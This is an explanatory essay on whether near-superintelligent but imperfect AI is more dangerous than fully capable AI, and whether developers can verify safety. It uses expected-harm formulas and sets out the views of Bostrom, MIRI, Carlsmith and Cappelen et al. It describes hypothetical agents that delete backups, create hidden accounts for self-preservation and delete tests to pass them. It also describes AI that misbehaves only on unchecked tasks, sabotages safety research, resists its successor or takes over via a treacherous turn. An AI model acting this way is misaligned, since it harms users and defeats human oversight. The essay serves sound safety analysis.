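# Whether a nearly superintelligent but imperfect AI is more dangerous than a fully capable one, and whether developers can verify that an AI is safe

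## What the two questions ask, and the terms they need

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Two of its open questions concern systems that are highly skilled but unreliable. One is whether such a system is more dangerous than one with no important gaps in its abilities. The other is whether developers can establish that a system is safe before they release it. Both questions have become practical because companies now sell AI models that outperform specialists at some kinds of work but fail at others that a competent person could do.

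Most of these models are large language models, programs that developers train first on huge amounts of text and then on practice tasks. A model that only answers questions does limited damage by itself, because a person decides what to do with the answer. An *agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a company's files or a payment account, to carry out a task in many steps. A person does not approve each step, so an agent's errors can take effect at once.

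### Capability and alignment

Capability is what a system can do. Alignment is whether it reliably acts as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, a spam filter does roughly what its makers want but can do almost nothing else, while a brilliant chemist may work for ends that the employer would abhor.

In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, published a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to the reading notes *Section 4a*, the company called the model its best-aligned so far "by a significant margin" but also wrote that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. These statements are consistent because harmful acts had become rarer, but a more capable model can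 do more damage when it does act badly. Since Anthropic was judging its own product, there is more reason to be cautious about its praise than about its warning.

Capability is not a single quantity either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. Test scores track something related to capability and can distort it. Words such as "near" are therefore less precise than they sound. A *near-superintelligent system* matches or beats leading experts at many tasks, but not all, and still makes serious errors. A *fully capable system* outperforms the best humans at virtually every task, and it may be aligned or misaligned. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* uses a similar-sounding term for a later stage, at which AI modestly exceeds people across almost all economically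 meaningful tasks.

Models' skills are uneven largely because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works well where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to show. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

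The same article describes two tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So a model can be superhuman at proving theorems and still be poor at judging which problems or precautions deserve attention.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

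The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that works on ambiguous problems for days and can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. Five months earlier, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick (2026) reported in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that its predecessor, Fable 5, ran for up to a dozen hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before the November launch, the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's own figures also show where the model falls short. It scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, compared with 17.9% for the previous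 version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, it scored 51.4%, slightly below the 53.9% of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which METR uses to measure how much work a model can do. It is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon is measured in human working time, not in how long the model runs unattended. A model with a forty-hour horizon fails about half its attempts at tasks that take a person forty hours, however quickly it works.

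METR updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main result, citing the news site The Information. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't necessarily mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks are barely easier for AI than thirty-minute ones. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

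Users' accounts add detail that the scores omit. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) says the models of September 2026 can do weeks of human work if people guide them properly. Two months later, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. In one trial, the model rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick's cross-checks found no major factual errors, but the first version was a dull series of pages and tests, and the model wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it had detected none of them itself. These are one person's trials without a scoring scheme, but they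 are directly relevant to safety, because somebody else has to find the errors that a system misses in its own work.

### Three sources of failure

An *imperfect* system is one liable to fail seriously through lack of skill, poor judgement or wrong goals. Suppose a company tells an agent to move its customer records to a new server by Monday.

- **Lack of skill.** The agent misreads a date format and corrupts thousands of records.
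- **Poor judgement.** The agent knows how to do the job but runs short of disk space, and it deletes the only backup in order to finish on time. This is a *reckless action*, a harmful step taken to finish an assigned task, without any further goal.
- **Wrong goals.** The agent moves the records correctly and also creates a hidden account that will preserve its own access. Nobody asked for that, and the job did not need it.

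A goal, in this sense, is an outcome that a system's behaviour steadily works towards. The word implies nothing about feelings or desires.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "misalignment" for systems that pursue something other than what people intended. They include specification gaming, in which a system follows the wording of an instruction but defeats its purpose, as when an agent told to make a program pass its tests deletes the tests. That case does not fit neatly under either bad judgement or a wrong goal. Grey and Segerie treat misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as a separate category. Misuse also grows with capability, but it can happen even when the system works exactly as its designers planned.

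Greater capability reduces lack of skill almost by definition. It may or may not improve judgement, and it makes a wrong goal more dangerous because the system becomes better at reaching it. Predicting whether the next model will be safer therefore requires knowing why the present one fails, and its actions alone seldom show the reason. A deleted backup looks the same whether the agent misunderstood the command, took a shortcut or meant to disable the company's recovery plan.

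Developers look for the cause in other evidence, such as the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. The company had reached a similar view of severe misbehaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview. The notes *Reckless Agentic Behavior* quote it as "fairly confident" that the model was attempting its assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals. That wording leaves some doubt about the cause, and the same doubt applies to the agents that broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026.

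### The three comparisons

Whether a nearly superintelligent but imperfect system is "more dangerous" depends on what it is compared with and how danger is measured. The usual measure is *expected harm*, which is the probability of each failure multiplied by the damage it would cause, summed over all uses.

A weak tool, such as an early chatbot, may fail far more often than a stronger system, but each failure does little harm, and people keep checking its work because its failures are so visible. They give the stronger system harder jobs, wider access and less scrutiny, so it plausibly does more harm. But a skilled system also prevents harm, for instance by finding a security flaw before a criminal does, and a fair comparison has to subtract the harm it prevents.

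A nearly superintelligent but imperfect system is more dangerous than a fully capable aligned one almost by definition. The aligned system rarely errs and acts as people intend, so any remaining danger comes mostly from the people who direct it. The comparison matters mainly for strategy. If the imperfect stage is the more dangerous one, developers might want to pass through it quickly, or to stay with weaker tools until they can skip most of it.

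If the fully capable system is misaligned, the answer probably reverses, and that system is the more dangerous one. It could outperform the people trying to contain it, while a nearly superintelligent system with the same wrong goal would still make mistakes that could expose it. But imperfect systems are already in wide use, and a fully capable misaligned one may never exist. Comparing two given systems can therefore give a different answer from also weighing how likely each is to arise.

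People often confuse the last two comparisons. Showing that an imperfect system is worse than a fully capable aligned one does not show that more capability will make AI safer, because the more capable successor may be misaligned. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, adds a reason not to hurry. It describes the stage when AI is just beginning to surpass people as a chance to practise alignment techniques when they matter, and to experience "wake-up calls", meaning misbehaviour serious enough to prompt action but, with luck, recoverable. This argument does not depend on the essay's outdated description of AI's limits, but it does depend on the early failures being survivable and on people learning from them.

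### Verification, testing and assurance

*Verification* means establishing, by proof, testing or inspection, that a system meets a stated requirement. The requirement is part of a *specification*, the exact statement of what the system must and must not do. For example, a specification might say that an agent must never delete a file outside its own folder. A programmer could prove that the surrounding software blocks every such command, a tester could run ten thousand jobs and count the violations, and an inspector could read the agent's chain of thought for signs that it was looking for a way round the block. All three have a definite rule to check, but much of what people want from an AI system, such as that it "use good judgement", is less definite.

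*Assurance* is a broader term for justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a given use, together with the evidence behind that confidence. A developer may present this evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. Test results go into the argument, but someone also has to show that they are not misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5. METR measured the model's abilities and used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It then asked OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

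Assurance is a state of confidence, so only people who have seen the evidence can have it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, though they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public cannot check all of that reasoning. METR disclosed in the companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

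The second question bears on the first because developers who find a fault before release can fix it or hold the system back. If they could measure exactly how often and how badly a system fails, they could limit it to uses where those failures are tolerable, which would remove much of the danger specific to imperfect systems. Without that knowledge, they learn about failures when the failures cause harm. Developers who know about a fault may still release the system, since, as Grey and Segerie note, competition creates pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. After release, faults that testing missed can still be caught through *oversight*, in which people or software check an AI's actions in time to stop or correct them.

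How much testing can find also depends on the source of failure. Testers can usually expose a lack of skill by setting tasks like those the system will meet in use. Poor judgement may appear only under a rare combination of pressure and opportunity. A wrong goal is the hardest to find because a misaligned model may recognize that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behave well until the test ends.

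## The argument that danger peaks just below full capability

A better AI system is less likely to fail at any single task, but people rely on it more and check it less. If reliance grows faster than reliability for a time and then more slowly, danger peaks just short of full capability. Whether this happens depends on how fast reliability, reliance and checking change, so the argument is easier to judge as a formula.

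### A formula for expected harm

Suppose people delegate N tasks to a system in a year. Let p be the chance that a task produces a serious fault, u the share of those faults that nobody catches in time, and D the average damage that an uncaught fault does. Expected harm for the year is then

H = N × p × u × D

Here N × p is the expected number of faults, and multiplying by u leaves the ones that escape oversight.

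A better system usually has a lower p, but it also has a higher N, because it is worth using for more things, and a higher D, because people trust it with more. An agent that controls a company's payments can bankrupt the company, which is much worse than the embarrassment that a program that drafts emails can cause its user.

The uncaught share, u, rises partly because difficult work is difficult to check and partly because people relax when a machine is nearly always right, as experiments on human supervisors have found. A comment on the online essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* adds that developers fix the faults they notice, so the faults that remain are increasingly ones that nobody can anticipate. Suppose a system has a hundred equally common kinds of fault and users catch ninety of them, so that u is 0.1. If the developers fix all ninety, p falls to a tenth of what it was,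 but u rises to 1 and exactly as much harm gets through as before.

To compare an old system (1) with its successor (2), divide one H by the other. Harm falls only if

p₁/p₂ > (N₂/N₁) × (u₂/u₁) × (D₂/D₁)

The danger falls only if p shrinks by a larger factor than N × u × D grows. If people delegate ten times as many tasks, miss twice the share of faults and expose five times as much to each fault, p has to fall more than a hundredfold. If p fell only tenfold, the successor would be ten times as dangerous as the system it replaced.

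For danger to peak, this condition must fail at first and hold later. There is some reason to expect that, because p can keep falling towards zero while two of the three growing factors have limits. The uncaught share cannot exceed 1, and N cannot exceed the amount of work there is to delegate. The third factor, D, complicates the argument because it can keep growing until everything is lost.

### A worked example

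The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

| System | N (tasks) | p (fault per task) | u (share uncaught) | D (damage per uncaught fault) | H (expected harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tool | 1 million | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Near-superintelligent | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $100,000 | $500 million |
| Fully capable | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
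| Fully capable, higher p | 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 | $10 million | $10 billion |

The weak tool and the near-superintelligent system each produce 10,000 serious faults a year, but the second does 5,000 times as much harm because 50 times as many of its faults go unnoticed and each of those does 100 times the damage. Heavier use does not explain the peak, because expected harm per task also rises from ten cents to five dollars, then falls to one cent for the fully capable system in the third row.

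At the last step, N grows tenfold, u doubles and D grows a hundredfold, a combined factor of 2,000. So p must fall more than 2,000-fold, to below one in 20 million, for the fully capable system to be safer. In the third row, p falls 100,000-fold and harm drops to a fiftieth. In the fourth, p falls a hundredfold, which would be a large improvement in most kinds of engineering, but harm still rises twentyfold and so no longer peaks just below full capability.

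Which row is nearer the truth depends on why systems fail. As capability grows, failures caused by lack of skill fall towards zero. But if the system's goals still make one task in a million go wrong, p stays at one in a million however capable the system becomes. The argument for a peak therefore assumes that whatever produces full capability also fixes the system's judgement and goals. Measurements across model generations give some idea of how p and D are changing, but nobody has a fully capable system to measure.

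One commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* expects errors to almost disappear at some extreme level of intelligence. The commenter argues that a smart but unwise system would be dangerous, but a much smarter one could simulate the world before acting in it. Because the simulation would be built from many identical parts, such as atoms and cells, a small amount of data would be enough to fit it. The commenter allows one exception, that no system can simulate a smarter one without in effect building it. This is a fair argument about skill, but it doesn't address goals, because a system could predict an action's results perfectly and take the action for a result that nobody else wants.

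### Faults that copies share, and faults that are deliberate

The formula describes independent accidents, but copies of an AI model are not independent, because they all run on the same *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. A flaw in the weights is present in every copy.

The third row of the table has a billion tasks, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of a fault. If the faults are independent, there is an average of one a year, and more than three in a year would happen about once in fifty years. If the copies always fail together, almost every year passes without a fault, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that every task fails at once. The formula gives the same H for both cases, but a billion losses of $10 million would exceed all the wealth in the world, and no unaffected part of the economy would remain to pay for repairs. Shared flaws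 also weaken oversight, since a copy that checks another's work may miss a fault for the same reason the other made it.

Copies of an AI can share goals as well as mistakes. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First aka. Deadly pre-Superintelligence*, an essay by the LessWrong user yrimon, argues that how much they share goals depends on whether their behaviour is shaped more by their weights or by their context, meaning the instructions and material each copy has been working with. When context dominates, copies pursue different goals, and people can use some of them to guard against others. Copies work towards the same goal when the weights dominate. The essay argues that shared memory, delegation between copies and training on long tasks all push copies towards a shared goal. AI companies have since added a good deal of delegation.

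Deliberate faults break the formula in a different way. Multiplying averages makes sense only if the chance of a fault doesn't depend on who is watching or how much is at stake. Suppose supervisors check 990 of every 1,000 tasks thoroughly and ignore the other ten. Random faults escape detection 1% of the time. But if a system can recognize the ten unchecked tasks and misbehaves only on them, its faults always escape detection, so the true u is 100 times the apparent one. If it also waits for the most valuable tasks, D is far above average too. Anyone who estimates p by counting faults in the checked tasks will get zero.

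### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which a long safety record misleads people. AI systems spread through transport, industry and the military. Investigators blame accidents, such as a driverless truck swerving into oncoming traffic, on the machines' poor judgement. Engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. The public concludes from real data that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a far more general system in an isolated environment. Its behaviour improves as its intelligence increases, so the researchers release it, and it takes over.

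Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." In the *treacherous turn*, an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough to succeed. In the formula, p falls for years and then jumps. The AI's record therefore looks best just before the disaster, and danger keeps rising after the turn instead of peaking below full capability.

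The turn can happen in several ways. A system might calculate that behaving well now will give it more power later. It might even accept being shut down if its successor is likely to have the same goals, and malfunction in a way that gives engineers false confidence in the next design. But the turn doesn't require earlier deception. In Bostrom's example, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can only do that by being useful and charming. When it becomes clever enough, it finds that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain works better. Even a complete record of its earlier reasoning would have contained no plot.

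*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum website, distinguishes a system's ability to take things by force instead of trading for them from its ability to resist operators who try to shut it down or change its goals. A system need not acquire both abilities at the same time. If it could resist correction but not yet seize much, the problem might still be manageable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are the best-known advocates of the view that a fully capable misaligned system is the worst case. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a system that completes long projects has to work around obstacles, much as a chess program changes its plans when the opponent interferes. People who try to switch the system off or retrain it are obstacles too. Its efforts to get around them are a nuisance while it is less capable than they are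 and an enormous problem once it is more capable. MIRI also argues that training rarely instils the exact goal developers intend. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it produced people who like sugar and fat, tastes that served them well until junk food existed. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments take strong action.

MIRI adds that many alignment problems do not appear at "passively safe" levels of capability, where a system could do little damage even if it tried. Those problems would first appear in a system that could defeat its developers. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* says that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal." A comment on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a gap between failures that developers can observe and one that "kills the observer".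 The comment argues that gradual progress would not close this gap, because safety methods would still have to work in conditions where nobody could have tested them.

This reasoning is a strong objection to treating good behaviour as proof, but good behaviour can still be evidence, particularly when the system is imperfect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned. If a misaligned system would pass every test, as a fully capable one might, the chance is still 10% after fifty passes. But if a misaligned system is fallible and would reveal its misalignment in 5% of tests, fifty independent passes lower the chance to below 1%.

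MIRI is more pessimistic. It says that when observers see an early AI deceive people clumsily, they decide that the behaviour is nothing to worry about. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a similar point in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, which compares AI companies with the builders of the tourist submersible *Titan*. A warning is useful only to people who know what to do about it, and the site says companies have not responded meaningfully to the warnings they already have.

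How bad a wrong goal would be is also open to dispute. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people's values differ without each difference being a catastrophe. A system whose values fell within the human range might be no worse a ruler than a stranger. Grace compares learning values with learning faces. An AI trained on many photographs almost never leaves out the nose, though a person drawing from memory might. An AI may similarly learn values close to human ones, but nobody knows how close is close enough. Grace concedes that training could accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goals, in which case its real ones could be almost anything. Grace also suspects that incentives can keep a narrower range of values in check when systems are more capable. If so, the same small misalignment would become more dangerous as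 capability grew.

The two comparisons can be combined by valuing a permanent loss of human control at $1 quadrillion, which is surely too low if everyone dies. In the third row of the table, the fully capable system does $490 million a year less ordinary harm than the near-superintelligent one. If moving to full capability raises the yearly chance of losing control by more than about one in two million, the added risk outweighs that saving. Nobody can estimate the chance nearly that precisely. With stakes this high, the comparison depends on how likely each kind of system is to cause a catastrophe, and hardly at all on ordinary faults.

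### Whether weaker systems could cause a catastrophe first

A near-superintelligent system may also have an appreciable chance of causing a catastrophe. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* asks whether something like "GPT-7" might destroy humanity before "GPT-20" can. The essay's example is an AI that bribes people into starting a nuclear war. Commenters add an engineered virus and a faked video that persuades a missile crew to launch. None of these requires an AI that outperforms people at everything, because the world already contains weapons and weak points that a moderately clever actor could exploit.

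The same essay gives a reason why a weaker misaligned system might take greater risks than a stronger one. Developers will probably replace it, and the replacement will have different goals unless the weaker system knows how to pass on its own. It therefore has something to gain from trying to stop the next model's release, even if the attempt will probably fail. The essay imagines a model that urges all its users to lobby their politicians against its successor, which would at least be an unmistakable warning. One commenter doubts the premise, since a model trained to finish whatever task it has might help build its successor without caring whose goals survive.

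This part of the argument applies only to systems with lasting goals, and according to the essay there is no particular reason to expect such systems soon. It describes "weak willed geniuses" that mostly do what their users say and are dangerous mainly in the wrong hands or when a single copy fixes on a harmful objective. Its description of AI as poor at long tasks is now out of date. This makes the argument more pressing, because AI systems have gained these abilities faster than people have learned what goals the systems have.

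Weaker systems could also cause a disaster without having a wrong goal. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues that practical skill comes from trying things and failing. A system that attempts something radically new, such as an experiment in advanced physics, has no past failures to learn from and could kill people by accident. The paper therefore treats fallibility as an added danger of superintelligence. Mistakes might foil some hostile plans, but a powerful enough system could defeat humanity without stretching its abilities. The argument counts against the idea that errors diminish at full capability, because a more capable system would also attempt harder things. One commenter replies that human mistakes in advanced mathematics have never helped chimpanzees in a conflict with people.

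Even if weaker systems attack first, they need not be more dangerous at any given moment. For example, near-superintelligent systems might pose a 1% risk of catastrophe in each of ten years, and a fully capable system might then pose a single 5% risk when it arrives. The combined risk over the ten years would be almost 10%, nearly twice the risk from the fully capable system, though no single year would be as dangerous as its arrival. The length of the near-superintelligent stage therefore matters as much as its yearly risk. MIRI expects this stage to be short, citing AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days. Language models have not followed that pattern in every skill, and MIRI itself predicted that weak AI would have uneven skills.

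### The sweet spot and the riskier zone beyond it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to linger in the middle stage rather than hurry through it, even if it is very dangerous. AI can speed up the development of more capable AI, but it can also do safety work, and the outcome depends on which of these feedback loops runs faster. Carlsmith identifies a "sweet spot" for safety work, in which AI is capable enough to radically improve people's ability to manage AI but is not in a position to take control of the world from humanity.

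The upper edge of the sweet spot depends on countermeasures as well as intelligence, so better computer security or closer monitoring would widen it, and AI could help to build both. Developers would then slow down within this range and spend the time on safety research, risk assessment and ways to restrain further development. They would slow down there because earlier AI assistants would be less useful and later ones could already take over.

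Suppose safety work in the middle stage reduces the fully capable system's p from one in a million to one in a billion. Under the illustrative figures, that would save almost $10 billion in every later year, as much as twenty years of harm at the near-superintelligent level. A calculation that counts only the harm done during the middle stage leaves out that stage's effect on everything that follows.

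Carlsmith calls the range of capability beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone". In this zone, AI systems could disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. Safety work can continue only if developers have already made enough progress in shaping the systems' motivations. The risk is greater if a single system could take over without help, or if there are many easy ways to take over.

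Carlsmith acknowledges that developers might not benefit from the sweet spot. Progress might be so fast that they pass through it in weeks, or they might be unable to get useful safety work out of the systems. The plan also depends on people stopping when they said they would. Carlsmith grants that racing ahead while promising to stop at the last moment "justifiably" invites scepticism, and that earlier restraint might make later restraint easier by giving people practice.

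The most fundamental objection is that there may be no level of capability at which an AI can solve alignment but is not yet dangerous. Solving alignment seems to require a deep understanding of how minds work and how to build them, and a system with that understanding may also know how to deceive its makers, escape or design a successor that shares its goals. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes their version of this argument. If they are right, people need a trustworthy AI before they can safely use AI to learn how to build one.

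One reply is that the first such systems may already be trustworthy enough. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points to models that learned to follow instructions from narrow examples, such as questions in English, and then did so in programming and in other languages. Early systems that match human experts might likewise keep following instructions when given more freedom than in training, and people could direct them to the remaining problems. This is some evidence, but indirect, because a model that switches from English to French gains nothing by disobeying, while a misaligned model with a chance to take over might.

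Carlsmith's account also suggests that solving alignment is the wrong threshold. AI could prove that important software has no security holes, watch for other AI systems acting without permission, or help rival governments agree on limits they can check. Many such small improvements might reduce the danger substantially, and none requires a complete theory of minds. This seems to me the better answer, but it is weaker for the work that matters most.

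Safety research is hard to evaluate, so a misaligned system that could not rebel might still produce subtly flawed safety research while working honestly on making AI more capable. Carlsmith lists this selective sabotage among the most serious objections, along with people's inability to judge the research even when it isn't sabotaged.

The sweet spot could also disappear if AI systems become able to disempower people before they can help them much. This could happen because models' skills are uneven, and training can reward a successful break-in far more easily than a well-designed safety test. A critic who replied to Carlsmith's essay observed that it treats capability as a single quantity and doesn't specify whose systems count, even though one careless developer could move past the sweet spot while the others wait. Carlsmith defended the simplification, but he acknowledges in the essay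 that the ability to disempower people might come first.

According to the "doomed climber" argument, partial success in safety work might be worse than none if it only lets people build more capable AI before a disaster. A developer who plans to stop before a system could disempower people, given the defences in place, also has to measure whether it could, and the system may have a reason to hide the answer.

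## The argument that partial safety work can make failure worse

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) present the "doomed climber" argument in *AI Safety*. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her get higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so a fall that would have broken a few bones might kill her instead. Giving her the chalk would therefore be irresponsible.

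The version for AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. The paper counts as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome people should expect.
3. AI will be more powerful at its first failure if people adopt the safety measure than if they don't.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

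If all four are true, people should withhold the measure. The second and third are about what can be expected, so the argument can still hold if someone occasionally gets lucky, such as a climber who lands on pillows. The argument also doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions, since sterilizing scalpels, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

The history of AI gives the third premise some support. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Sterri and Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that this and other alignment techniques have arguably been crucial to AI's commercial success. Anthropic has compared a capable model to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients end up on more dangerous climbs.

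### How certain failure has to be

Suppose that without a safety measure, a failure is certain and does 10 units of damage. The measure postpones failure until it would do 1,000 units. If the later failure is also certain, the measure adds 990 units of damage. If the later failure has probability q, the expected damage with the measure is 1,000 × q, so the measure reduces expected damage whenever q is below 1 in 100.

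The argument therefore doesn't require the later disaster to be certain. A measure that left only a 10% chance of it would still raise the expected harm tenfold. The result depends on the ratio of the two harms. If the harm from the later failure were only 20, the measure would reduce expected harm at any q below one half. The calculation also leaves out any good the system does in the meantime. If that benefit were 200, the threshold in the first example would rise from 1% to 21%.

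Cappelen and colleagues admit in a footnote that above a certain height any fall kills the climber, so chalk can do no further harm. They doubt that the harm from AI has a similar limit, because a system could do worse than kill everyone. But for someone who thinks the first really dangerous failure would be fatal, as Yudkowsky does, postponing it is almost entirely beneficial.

A calculation over several years illustrates the certainty premise. Suppose the damage from a disaster starts at 1 and grows by half each year. If the chance of a disaster is 50% every year, the expected damage from the first one is 2. If safety work cuts the chance to 40%, the expected damage rises to 4, because the disaster tends to come later. At 30%, the expected damage has no upper limit. This is the same predicament as the climber's, and it arises because a constant yearly risk makes disaster certain in the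 long run.

But the risk need not stay constant. If it starts at 10% and falls by two thirds each year, the chance of a disaster ever happening is below 15%. Even if the possible damage doubles every year, the total expected harm stays below 0.3 times the damage possible in the first year. So the argument depends on whether safety improves faster than the possible damage grows, the same comparison as in the formula for expected harm.

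### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists say that safety can win this race. The paper gives three reasons for doubt:

- **Bottlenecking.** Every safety mechanism relies on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a physical off switch, and this limits how reliable the mechanism can be.
- **The perfection barrier.** Safety requires precision, which gets harder and harder to improve, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board.
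- **Equilibrium fluctuation.** AI can strengthen safety as well as cause harm, but even if the two keep pace on average, harm will sometimes be ahead. The paper compares them to Superman and Lex Luthor, both growing stronger. One brief reversal is enough for a disaster, and the later it comes, the worse it is.

These arguments are reasons to expect difficulty, but none shows that failure is certain. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times will all fail only once in a million. Independence is hard to achieve, particularly when copies of one model check each other, but the limit on a single mechanism doesn't apply to the whole system. Fluctuations won't inevitably reverse safety's lead if that lead keeps widening. The perfection barrier seems the most troublesome of the three arguments, at least for accidents, since a deliberate takeover would itself require considerable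 precision.

Supporters of mitigation accept that an AI will fail and try to limit the damage, like putting a net under a climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that people also have to build and run these safeguards, and that repairing damage takes more precision than causing it. Cancelling the ripples from a stone is much harder than throwing it into a pond, and some harms, such as death, can't be reversed. They add that mitigation could spread out the possible dates of failure, which increases the expected damage if damage grows ever faster over time. For example, if damage equals the square of the number of years until failure, a failure in year five causes 25 units of damage. An even chance of failure in year two or year eight has the same average date, but the expected damage is 34 units.

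They concede, though, that handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber get higher and also give her something to grab as she fell. The higher fall might then do less damage, in which case the second premise would no longer hold. Many AI safeguards resemble handles more than chalk. For example, people can trust an agent with more jobs if it can't delete files outside its own folder, and it does less damage when it goes wrong. The argument is much stronger against work that only makes failures rarer.

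Holists object to judging a policy by its first failure. The paper's example is a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If the police can save only the village, saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly but still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI is less predictable. Nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen, and an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent them. An AI that seems safe might also attract more funding and bring the final disaster forward.

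Other holists hope that people will learn from a serious failure. The paper replies that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. But what people learn on one climb can change the odds on the next. Still other holists argue that AI's benefits outweigh the risk. The paper replies that nobody can predict the long-term benefits and harms with any confidence. That is true, but it is equally a problem for the claim that safety work is harmful overall.

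### Responses to the paper

*AI safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) appeared in *Philosophical Studies*. No other journal article seems to have answered it directly, but readers responded in an online discussion. One conceded that the criticism applied to their own proposed alignment methods, but observed that people are rushing ahead even without promising methods. If so, withholding safety work doesn't keep AI at a low level of power. Another said that the climbing example doesn't fit the central safety proposal, which is to pause or halt AI development. A successful pause would make the first failure happen at a lower level of power, so the third premise would be false. The paper mentions bans and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from its argument.

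Two of the three philosophers later dropped the assumption that failure is certain. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe four ways humanity might survive: the science proves too hard, people ban the research, powerful systems turn out to have compatible goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They still think bottlenecks make the fourth difficult. They also argue that preventing small accidents could backfire, because accidents might persuade people to support a ban.

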